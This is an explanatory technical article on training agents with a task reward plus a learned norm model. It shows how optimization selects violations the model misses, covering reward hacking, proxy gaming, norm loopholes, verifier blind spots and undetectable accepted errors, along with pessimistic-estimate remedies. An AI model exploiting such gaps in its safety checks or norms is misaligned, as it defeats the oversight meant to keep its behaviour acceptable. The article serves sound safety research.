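# Task reward pressure and errors in learned norm models

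## Training an agent with a task reward and a learned norm model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. The reward usually measures only how well the agent does its task. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes a post-office robot that earns reward for every form it stamps, whether it helps the customers or ignores them. Developers can add a second signal from a separate model that has learned from examples or human judgements which behaviour people accept. But this model makes mistakes, and an agent that searches hard for reward tends to settle on violations that increase its task reward and that the model wrongly accepts.

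### The two signals and their errors

An agent's *policy* gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in each situation. The *task reward* is the score for doing the job. The *norm model* estimates whether, or how badly, an action or outcome breaks a norm. Engineers often train it to score cost or harm, and call it a cost model or a harm model. For example, the cost model in *OSIL* (2026) estimates the probability that an action in a given situation belongs to non-preferred behaviour.

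A norm model can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is a real violation that it scores as acceptable, and a *false alarm* is acceptable behaviour that it scores as a violation. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to spot harmful and power-seeking choices in text games. Their average recall was 89.6%, so they missed about one real instance in ten. During training, a false alarm drives the agent away from harmless behaviour and lowers its task reward, and a developer can see the drop in the score. A missed violation goes unpenalised, so if it increases task reward, training reinforces it and the score goes up.

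Many norm models output a probability, which is reliable only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. In the example given in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), about 60% of the predictions a model makes at 0.6 confidence should be right. A model can classify well without being well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which screen text for harmful content, and finds that two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, have less reliable confidence estimates than its own LLaDA-Guard. It also counts the errors each model makes with more than 90% confidence. Such errors are dangerous when training an agent, because the agent receives almost no penalty for a violation that the norm model confidently misses.

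Calibration also holds only on average. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred plans a violation probability of 0.03, about three of them are violations, and calibration does not prevent the agent from preferring those plans.

### Four ways to combine the signals

Write $R(a)$ for the task value of an action or plan $a$, and $\hat v(a)$ for the norm model's predicted probability that it is a violation. The simplest method is a **weighted penalty**:

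$$\text{score}(a) = R(a) - \lambda\,\hat v(a)$$

The penalty weight λ is the amount of task reward the agent will give up to avoid a violation predicted with certainty. One variant, which Mujtaba and colleagues use as a baseline, subtracts a fixed amount when the predicted harm exceeds a threshold and nothing otherwise.

λ is hard to choose because the two signals may be on different scales, and Al Nahian and colleagues warn that summing rewards can produce a compromise policy that neither respects the norms nor finishes the task. In practice, task performance often determines the weight. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1000 and set the upper limit at the largest weight up to which the average return stayed above 75% of the return with no penalty. In one environment, CarGoal, no weight met that rule, so the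 paper used 0.3.

A **constraint** replaces the fixed price with a budget. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the task reward that policy π earns in expectation and $J_C(\pi)$ the cost it runs up in expectation. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. The usual technique, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out compactly, turns this back into a penalty, but one whose weight moves:

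$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and updating λ itself. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the update $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where η is a small step size and λ cannot fall below zero. λ rises when the policy's cost $J_C(\pi)$ is over the budget $d$ and falls when it is under. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this in a language model, where λ rose while the model's cost exceeded the limit and fell afterwards.

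With a learned norm model, the agent has only a prediction of $J_C$. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this method needs a more accurate estimate of cost than of reward. Reward estimates can be far off and still help if they rank the actions correctly. But the multiplier λ depends on whether the cost estimate is above or below the limit $d$, so a slight underestimate near $d$ lowers λ when it should rise.

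**Policy shaping** leaves the task reward alone and uses the norm model to re-rank or block actions at the moment of choice. Mujtaba and colleagues mix two probability distributions over the available actions:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{task}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{norm}}(a)$$

The first comes from an agent trained only for the task, the second comes from the classifiers, and α (between 0 and 1) is the weight given to the classifiers. The agent needs no retraining. Al Nahian and colleagues instead apply the idea during training, multiplying the agent's raw preference for each action by the difference between the classifier's "normative" and "non-normative" scores.

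The last method is a **ranked order**, in which the agent limits predicted violations before it considers the task at all. Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning works this way, and Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, builds on it in an architecture called π-NoCCHIO. The agent keeps two estimates for every action $a$ in situation $s$: $Q_R$, the task reward it expects, and $Q_V$, the violations it expects, each counting as −1. It selects in two steps:

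$$A^* = \arg\max_{a} Q_V(s,a), \qquad \pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a \in A^*} Q_R(s,a)$$

Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous taxi that sees a customer at the roadside, in a city with a 50 km/h limit and a parking spot nearby. Stopping in the road has an expected reward of 100, while driving on at 70, 50 or 30 km/h has an expected reward of 80, 60 or 40. Stopping in the road and driving at 70 each break a norm, so the taxi discards both and drives on at 50, the better of the two remaining options. Neufeld's version can also keep every action whose expected violations stay within a threshold, and Alcaraz adds a tolerance margin for users who find the strict rule too rigid. Alcaraz avoids using a penalty because, if the task reward has no upper bound, some reward may be large enough to outweigh the penalty for a violation.

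People write the norms by hand, and a symbolic reasoner decides whether the taxi has broken one. Learning affects norm compliance only through $Q_V$. If a learned norm model supplied the violation signal, $Q_V$ would not count the violations that model missed, and the ranking would treat them as compliant behaviour.

### Three plans

Suppose an agent chooses among three plans under a weighted penalty with λ = 10.

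| Plan | In truth | Task value | Predicted violation probability | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compliant | 5 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| B | Violation, caught | 8 | 0.90 | −1 |
| C | Violation, missed | 9 | 0.03 | 8.7 |

If the agent's search finds only A and B, it chooses A. The norm model has worked as intended, since the agent would have chosen B without the penalty. With more training, or more candidates to pick from, the same agent finds C and chooses it, even though neither the norm model nor λ has changed.

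Raising λ looks like the obvious response, but it doesn't help:

$$\text{score}(C) - \text{score}(A) = (9 - 5) - \lambda\,(0.03 - 0.05) = 4 + 0.02\lambda$$

C leads A at every λ from zero upwards, and its lead grows with λ, from 4.2 at λ = 10 to 24 at λ = 1000. The norm model scores C as safer than A, so giving the norm model more weight only increases C's lead.

The other methods do no better, because they also choose C. A limit of $d = 0.1$ allows both A and C, and C earns more, while a limit of 0.04 allows only C. In policy shaping, if $P_{\text{norm}}$ is proportional to the predicted odds against a violation (19 to 1 for A, 1 to 9 for B and about 32 to 1 for C), C receives 63% of the probability and A 37%. The task agent also prefers C, so no value of α puts A ahead. The strict ranked order selects C at the first step, before considering task reward.

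An adjustable multiplier can fail to prevent unsafe actions even when it is updated with real-world feedback. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a small example. Its agents learn inside a learned simulator that predicts reward and cost, while the multiplier, λ, is adjusted using the cost measured in real episodes. In the example, a safe action earns 0, an unsafe one earns 1 and has a true cost of 1, the cost limit is zero, and the cost model predicts no cost for either action. The agent takes the unsafe action, and the real cost raises λ by the same amount every round, without end. The agent keeps taking the unsafe action because λ multiplies a predicted cost of zero for both actions.

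With plans A and C, the same feedback would do harm, because each increase in λ widens C's lead over A. The feedback also assumes that somebody measures the true cost. If the multiplier is instead updated from the norm model's own predictions, it falls to zero, because the predicted cost of 0.03 is below the limit of 0.1.

### Two failures with other causes

A penalty set too low also produces violations. Between A and B, the agent takes B whenever $8 - 0.9\lambda > 5 - 0.05\lambda$, which happens when λ is below about 3.5. Here the norm model is right, and its output of 0.90 is visible in the log. The developer can fix the problem by raising λ, but not too far. When Shmueli and Shperberg set the weight on casualties in a battle game to five times the level at which casualties and reward count equally, their agents avoided combat and won nothing. The log does not reveal the problem with plan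 C, because the norm model's output for it is 0.03, lower than the 0.05 for the compliant plan.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a robot that samples several candidate movements and executes the one that a checker scores highest. The checker is a physics simulator into which they introduced errors on purpose. They make the same distinction between an "accepted unsafe choice", where the task score outweighs a predicted violation, and a "missed unsafe choice", where the checker predicts no violation. A safety-first rule, which considers only candidates with no predicted violation, eliminates accepted unsafe choices by construction, but it didn't eliminate missed ones. With noise in the predicted object positions, the number of decisions that ended in a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.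 Some of that rise may be because they excluded decisions where no candidate looked safe, which are rarer with more candidates. Still, Khattar and colleagues are right that no rule based on the checker's own predictions can filter out missed unsafe choices.

The other failure is a norm model trained on the wrong norms. Al Nahian and colleagues trained theirs on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one boy misbehaves and the other sets an example, and they note that its labels hold for the particular society it represents. A model could reproduce those labels perfectly and still misjudge conduct elsewhere. One could distinguish this failure from plan C by showing the disputed plan to the people who labelled the training data. If they object to the plan, the model has failed to apply their judgement to a new case, and more labels from them may help. If they approve of it, more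 of their labels will only reinforce the mistake.

Alcaraz describes a further problem, norm avoidance, in which the agent exploits loopholes in the norms. For example, a taxi that is allowed to speed when its customer is late could waste time until the exemption applies. The judge of violations makes no error in this case, because the rule permits the behavior.

### Distance from a reference policy

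Plan C did no damage until the search reached it, which is one reason to limit how far training can carry a policy from its starting point. The standard measure of that distance is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a trained policy π and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in situation $h$, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)}$$

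The reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and the divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy always picks an option that the reference picks half the time, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If the reference picks that option only once in a hundred times, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6.

Developers subtract this KL divergence, times a weight β, from the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in language-model training, the subtraction keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. The same reasoning applies to a norm model. Suppose the reference policy picks A half the time and C once in a hundred. At λ = 10, always choosing A then scores 4.5 − 0.69β and always choosing C scores 8.7 − 4.6β, so A comes out ahead once β passes about 1.07. Changing λ alone could not put A ahead. But the KL term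 contains no information about norms, so it penalizes a harmless new action as heavily as a harmful one. If the reference policy already picked C as often as A, no value of β would put A ahead.

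## Mathematical results on how optimization selects the norm model's errors

The norm model gave Plan C a violation probability of only 0.03, although the plan was a violation. Errors like this have three main sources. *Random noise* scatters a model's estimates around the truth, in a pattern that would change if engineers retrained the model on a fresh sample. *Extrapolation* errors occur off-distribution, on behaviour unlike the training data. A *systematic blind spot* is a kind of behaviour that the model misjudges every time, for example because the people who labelled the data could not see what was wrong with it. Averaging several models reduces noise, and extra labels for unfamiliar behaviour reduce extrapolation errors. Averaging does not remove a blind spot, and extra labels help only if they come from somebody who can recognise the violation.

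### Random noise and the lowest estimate

Suppose a norm model estimates the cost of $n$ plans. Plan $i$ has true cost $c_i$, and the estimate is $\hat c_i = c_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. No single estimate is biased, but the agent looks for the lowest one. The lowest estimate is never above the estimate for any particular plan, so on average it cannot be above that plan's true cost. This holds for every plan, including the truly cheapest:

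$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat c_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i c_i$$

The errors need not be independent or normally distributed. The left side is strictly smaller if noise sometimes puts another plan below the plan whose true value is lowest.

To see how large the gap can be, suppose every plan is a violation with a true cost of 1, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.3. The last column of the table adds one compliant plan, with a true cost of 0 and the same noise, and gives the chance that at least one violation has a lower estimated cost than the compliant plan.

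| Violations searched | Average lowest estimate | Chance that some violation scores below 0.1 | Chance that a violation beats the compliant plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 13% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 74% | 46% |

The norm model is equally accurate in every row, and each violation still costs 1. Only the size of the search changes.

*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) describes the reverse of this bias, in which an agent picks the highest of several noisy reward estimates and so overestimates its reward. For $n$ equally good actions with noise spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the highest estimate is too high by $\varepsilon\,(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. This average error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, however many actions there are. It has no such limit when the noise is normal, which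 is why the averages in the table keep falling.

The bias can also build up over time. Thrun and Schwartz studied Q-learning, which updates an action's value using the highest estimated value in the situation that follows, so an overestimate in one situation raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it. For a goal worth 1 at the end of a 60-step path, with five actions at each step, they calculated that learning should fail once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.009. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to costs. When an agent is over its cost limit, training pushes it towards the action with the lowest estimated cost, and underestimates spread to earlier actions in the same way. They also measured such underestimates in simulation.

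*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this bias its name in decision analysis. When three options have equal true value, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart. For options three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. In the table above, the compliant plan is more than three standard deviations better than each violation. That gap protects the agent fairly well against ten violations but not against a thousand.

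Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. A reader's comment under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50 coins. Nine others have very noisy labels, the highest of which reads 60, but each holds 45. Somebody who knows which labels are noisy should take the box labelled 50. If all the labels were equally noisy and the prior were the same for every box, the correction would pull every estimate towards the prior by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. The correction can therefore make predictions less biased without changing the agent's choice, unless it includes information about which estimates are less reliable.

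### How task reward adds to the bias

The agent in the table only minimizes cost. Suppose it instead maximizes $R - \lambda\hat c$ with λ = 10, and has a compliant plan with reward 5 and an estimated cost of exactly zero. A violation with reward 5 scores higher than this plan only if its estimated cost is below zero, which happens about once in 2,300 violations with the same noise as before. A violation with reward 8 needs an estimated cost below only 0.3, which happens about once in 100. If the search covers 100 violations, increasing their reward from 5 to 8 raises the chance that at least one scores higher than the compliant plan from 4% to 63%.

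Raising the penalty to λ = 100 lowers the chance for the more profitable violations to 6%, because most of their estimates are still close to 1. But no λ can bring it below the 4% that noise produces when violations earn nothing extra.

The problem is worse when the violations that earn the most task reward are also the ones that the norm model underestimates most. An unusual shortcut could be both if it saves more time than familiar ones and the norm model was trained on few examples of it. Searching for task reward then leads to missed violations even if the agent uses the norm model only to veto the final plan.

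There is also a limit to how much real improvement a search can extract from a model trained on limited data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The agent chooses among them using $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and its KL divergence from a reference policy may not exceed $K$. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

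$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, this ceiling stops rising, although the learned score can continue to go up. For $pM$ = 1,000 the crossover is at a KL divergence of 7.6, and for a million it is at 14.5, so a thousand times more data does not even double the useful budget. The same functional form fitted their experiments with language models closely. The bound concerns average reward, though, and an average can improve while a few serious violations get through.

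### Extrapolation: low training error and high regret

Off-distribution errors are harder to bound because they barely affect the usual accuracy figures. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) asked when a low error on the training data guarantees a good policy. They assume that the training data come from a distribution $D$ over situation-action pairs. A learned reward passes their test if its average error under $D$, as a fraction of the true reward's range, is at most ε. The agent adopts a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The *regret* of that policy is its shortfall in true reward, on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. $D$ is *safe* if every learned reward that passes the test leads to a regret below a chosen limit $L$.

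They begin with a reassuring theorem. If $D$ gives every pair some probability, then a small enough ε makes it safe. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range } J_R}{\text{range } R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $R$ here is the true reward, $J_R$ is the total of it that a policy collects, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The trouble is the minimum of $D$. The factors involving γ and the ranges multiply to at most $1/\sqrt 2$. If the rarest pair makes up a millionth of the data and $L$ is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. The bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt 2$, so a better proof would not relax it much.

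In practice, engineers stop training once the learned reward's average error is within some achievable ε. Fluri and colleagues show that the data distribution $D$ is then unsafe whenever some policy with a regret of at least $L$ stays within a region to which $D$ gives a probability below ε. Their proof constructs a learned reward that equals the true reward everywhere except in that region, where it is very high. The region is so rare in the data that the average error stays within ε, but the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward.

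The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. If a style makes up one example in 2,000, a norm model can be wrong about all of those examples by the full range of the scale and still have an average error of only 0.0005. Collecting more varied data does not always help. Suppose ε is 0.001 and there are a thousand bad policies, no two of which take the same action in the same situation. In any data set, at least one of these policies accounts for no more than a thousandth of the examples, so every possible $D$ is unsafe.

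In the standard method for training language models on human preferences, the data come from the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that this set-up is still unsafe even with a KL penalty if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability.

These theorems treat the whole reward as learned. If developers know the task reward exactly and the norm model's output lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is milder, because the model's errors can at most remove a violation's penalty. A missed violation then scores higher than the best compliant plan only if it earns more task reward or if the model also wrongly penalizes the compliant plan. Task reward pressure favors exactly those violations that earn more task reward.

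The results also concern the worst case in a second sense, because a data distribution counts as unsafe if even one learned reward that passes the test leads to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues point out that neural networks often do much better than their worst case, and leave open how many real failures have this cause.

### Heavy-tailed errors and KL limits

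*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well a KL limit contains the damage depends on how common very large errors are. The paper writes the learned score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

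The proof uses a simple construction. Suppose that under the reference policy a score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t$ of at least 1, so the average score is 1.5. A new policy raises the chance of a score above 10,000 to one in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is about 15 higher, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.02. If it instead raises the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount and the KL divergence is 0.0003. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, either change would add about 10 to the average and have a KL divergence of about 10. If the enormous scores come from error, the new policy in the heavy-tailed case gains no real value, even though it behaves like the reference almost all the time.

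By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true value achieved by the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

The independence assumption matters a great deal, as a counterexample shows. The true value is a standard normal variable, and the model adds zero-mean noise with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and makes no error otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet among options with extremely high scores, the average true value tends to zero, because mediocre options with large positive errors are far more common than excellent options. A norm model that is noisy about one class of behaviour and accurate about the rest would have the same weakness.

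Heavy tails are not the main worry for many norm models, because their output is a probability and the error in $R - \lambda\hat v$ can never exceed λ. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. Cost models with unbounded outputs lack this protection. Developers could cap the output, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can misrepresent what matters, as when a trading agent stops distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones. Similarly, a capped harm model would treat one death the same as a thousand.

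Another response is to change the measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Raising the ratio to a power makes the divergence large when a policy turns a very rare event into a merely rare one. For the two heavy-tailed policies above, the divergence of order 2 rises from 13.8 to 18.4, while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite for a family of heavy tails that thin out faster than the power law in the example. A limit of order 2 also keeps it finite for any score with a finite variance, including the one in the example. The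 guarantee covers only how far errors can inflate the score, so a policy within the limit may still be no better than the reference, or worse.

### Proxies that are accurate only near a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee about the true reward. They start from how people choose a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In a traffic simulation, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes when cars drive as people normally do. But a policy that optimizes speed makes its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

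Their definition requires the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ to have a correlation $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The central theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement:

$$\frac{\Delta J_R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\tilde R}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

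Here $\Delta J$ is the new policy's gain over the base policy, σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' behaviour. (The Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so the two remedies are closely related.)

Suppose $r$ = 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If the new policy always picks an option that the base policy picks half the time, $\chi^2$ is 1, and the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If the base policy picks that option one time in a hundred, as the reference policy did with plan C, $\chi^2$ is 99, and the theorem guarantees no improvement unless the proxy gain exceeds about six standard deviations. The KL divergence in that case is only 4.6.

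Laidlaw and colleagues also compare policies by their *occupancy measures*, or how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. KL penalties in language-model training compare only action probabilities. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy had almost the same action probabilities, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The base policy had a true reward of −73 (in thousands), and optimizing the proxy without a penalty produced −599. An action-based KL penalty only matched the base policy, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty reached −48. Both penalty results use the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer who cannot observe the true reward would have to guess.

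The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, and this condition matters for norms. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) looks for the policy that performs best under the least favourable true reward consistent with the correlation. The derivation shows that the correlation places no restriction on the true reward for situations and actions that the reference policy never visits. So if a reference policy never attempts some kind of violation, a norm model's good record on that policy's behaviour is no evidence that the model would detect that kind of violation.

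### Blind spots and the training record

Extrapolation errors can in principle be detected once a policy reaches unfamiliar situations, but a systematic blind spot can also occur in familiar ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a language model that earns a reward of 1 whenever a fixed automatic checker accepts its response. The checker accepts every correct response, but also some wrong ones. These wrongly accepted responses correspond to violations that a norm model misses.

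Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that training increases $q$ exactly when

$$q\,\lvert u_{\text{err}} - u_{\text{cor}}\rvert^2 \;+\; (u_{\text{cor}} - u_{\text{rej}})\cdot(u_{\text{err}} - u_{\text{cor}}) \;>\; 0$$

Each $u$ is the direction of parameter change that makes one group of responses more likely, either accepted errors, correct responses or rejected responses. The first term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ when the directions are fixed, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves. The second term is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones.

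In the simplest case, the model has one response of each kind and a separate adjustable preference for each. The condition then reduces to $q > 1/2$, so training amplifies whichever accepted response is already more common. Real models share parameters across responses, which can let accepted errors grow from a much smaller starting share. Moya and colleagues' checker gives every accepted response the same reward. If missed violations also earned more task reward, they could come to dominate from an even smaller starting share.

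The paper's other results concern what developers can learn from the training record, which includes every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. True correctness never influences the checker, so the record would have the same distribution whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong. A monitor that uses only the record can't tell the two cases apart. An adjustment based on the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct responses. If the correct responses and the accepted errors swapped places, the record would look the same, and the adjustment would do the opposite of what the developer wanted. A KL penalty has the same limitation.

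This impossibility result concerns only one source of information. A person who reads the responses, or a second checker with different weaknesses, may well notice what the record doesn't show. Moya and colleagues use audits, which provide the true label for some accepted responses. They prove that a correction based on these audits can both reduce accepted errors and increase correct responses if it is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the checker's reward. The correction did both in their experiments with a language model.

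### Whether real norm models meet the conditions

The proofs show what can happen under stated conditions, but there is little direct evidence about how often norm models meet those conditions. The closest measurements come from models that score the general quality of text. Kwa and colleagues examined two of these, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 chatbot responses were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. This makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for failures in models like these, although the search covered only a tiny part of the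 possible text.

The favourable theorem requires errors to be independent of true value as well as light-tailed, so light tails alone are not enough for safety. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate the independence assumption, since other researchers have found overoptimization in models of this type. Independence is even less plausible for norm models. A model can miss a violation only when the behaviour breaks the norm, so the size of its error depends on whether the norm is broken.

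Laidlaw and colleagues checked their own condition and found that proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy in all five of their environments. They could do this because they had the true reward or, for language models, a larger reward model that stood in for it. The equivalent check for a norm model requires true violation labels for the reference policy's behaviour. To learn whether the model's errors also matter under task pressure, researchers need labels for the behaviour that the optimized agent finds, and they can't collect those until the agent has found it.

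## What pessimistic norm estimates can guarantee

Nobody can label behaviour that the agent has not yet found, but developers can make the agent cautious about behaviour on which the norm model has little data. They replace each estimated cost with a *pessimistic estimate*, which moves towards "violation" wherever the norm model is uncertain:

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + k\,u(a)$$

Here $\hat c(a)$ is the norm model's estimate for option $a$, $u(a)$ is its *epistemic uncertainty*, the kind that comes from too little data, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. The agent uses $\tilde c$ in place of $\hat c$ in its penalty or constraint. In a weighted penalty, the adjustment can change the agent's choice only if some estimates are less certain than others, as is also true of Smith and Winkler's correction.

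### The guarantee and its condition

Suppose the pessimistic estimate is at least as high as the true cost for every available option, so that $c(a) \le \tilde c(a)$. If a policy π keeps its expected pessimistic cost within a limit $d$, then

$$J_C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,\tilde c(a) \;\le\; d$$

so its true cost is within the limit too. The proof does not depend on how the agent found π, which means that the guarantee survives any amount of task pressure. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for agents that plan inside a learned simulator, where the uncertainty term must also cover errors in predicting what happens next.

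The condition is hard to meet because the bound has to hold for whichever option the agent chooses. A bound that holds for 99% of options gives no protection if task pressure leads the agent to one of the others. Having 99% confidence in each bound is also not enough. With a thousand options and independent errors, the chance that all the bounds hold is about 0.00004.

If the errors are normal and $u$ is their true standard deviation, a modestly larger $k$ solves this problem. For 95% confidence that every bound holds, $k$ must be 1.6 for one option, 3.9 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. An option for which $u$ is far too small is a harder problem.

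Developers don't need a bound on every option if they test the finished policy on fresh labels. The search didn't use those labels, so a single bound on that policy's cost is enough.

### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task, typically neural networks that start from different random weights. The average of their predictions is the estimate, and their disagreement is $u$. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced this way of estimating uncertainty with neural-network ensembles, which researchers had previously used mainly to improve accuracy.

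A *Gaussian process* starts from a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related. Combined with data, it gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input, and the standard deviation serves as $u$. The standard deviation is small near the training inputs and grows away from them. If the kernel is fixed, it depends only on where the data lie, so it stays the same even if the observed values vary much more sharply than the kernel implies.

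A *Bayesian posterior* assigns a probability to each candidate norm or reward function given the evidence. The agent can use the spread of costs across the candidates as $u$, or plan for the worst of them. Some methods build the caution into training instead. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to overestimate the probability of failure. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) overestimates cost and underestimates reward for behaviour outside the data.

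### The three plans with uncertainty

In the earlier example, plan A was compliant and plan C was a missed violation with a higher task value. Suppose an ensemble now supplies the predictions, with $k = 2$.

| Plan | Predicted violation probability | Uncertainty | Pessimistic estimate | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| C, if the ensemble disagrees | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
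| C, if the ensemble agrees | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

If the ensemble disagrees about C, A's lead is $0.36\lambda - 4$, so A is ahead once λ exceeds about 11. Without the adjustment, no value of λ could put A ahead. A constraint with a limit of 0.1 allowed both plans without the adjustment and now allows only A, but a limit of 0.04 allows neither.

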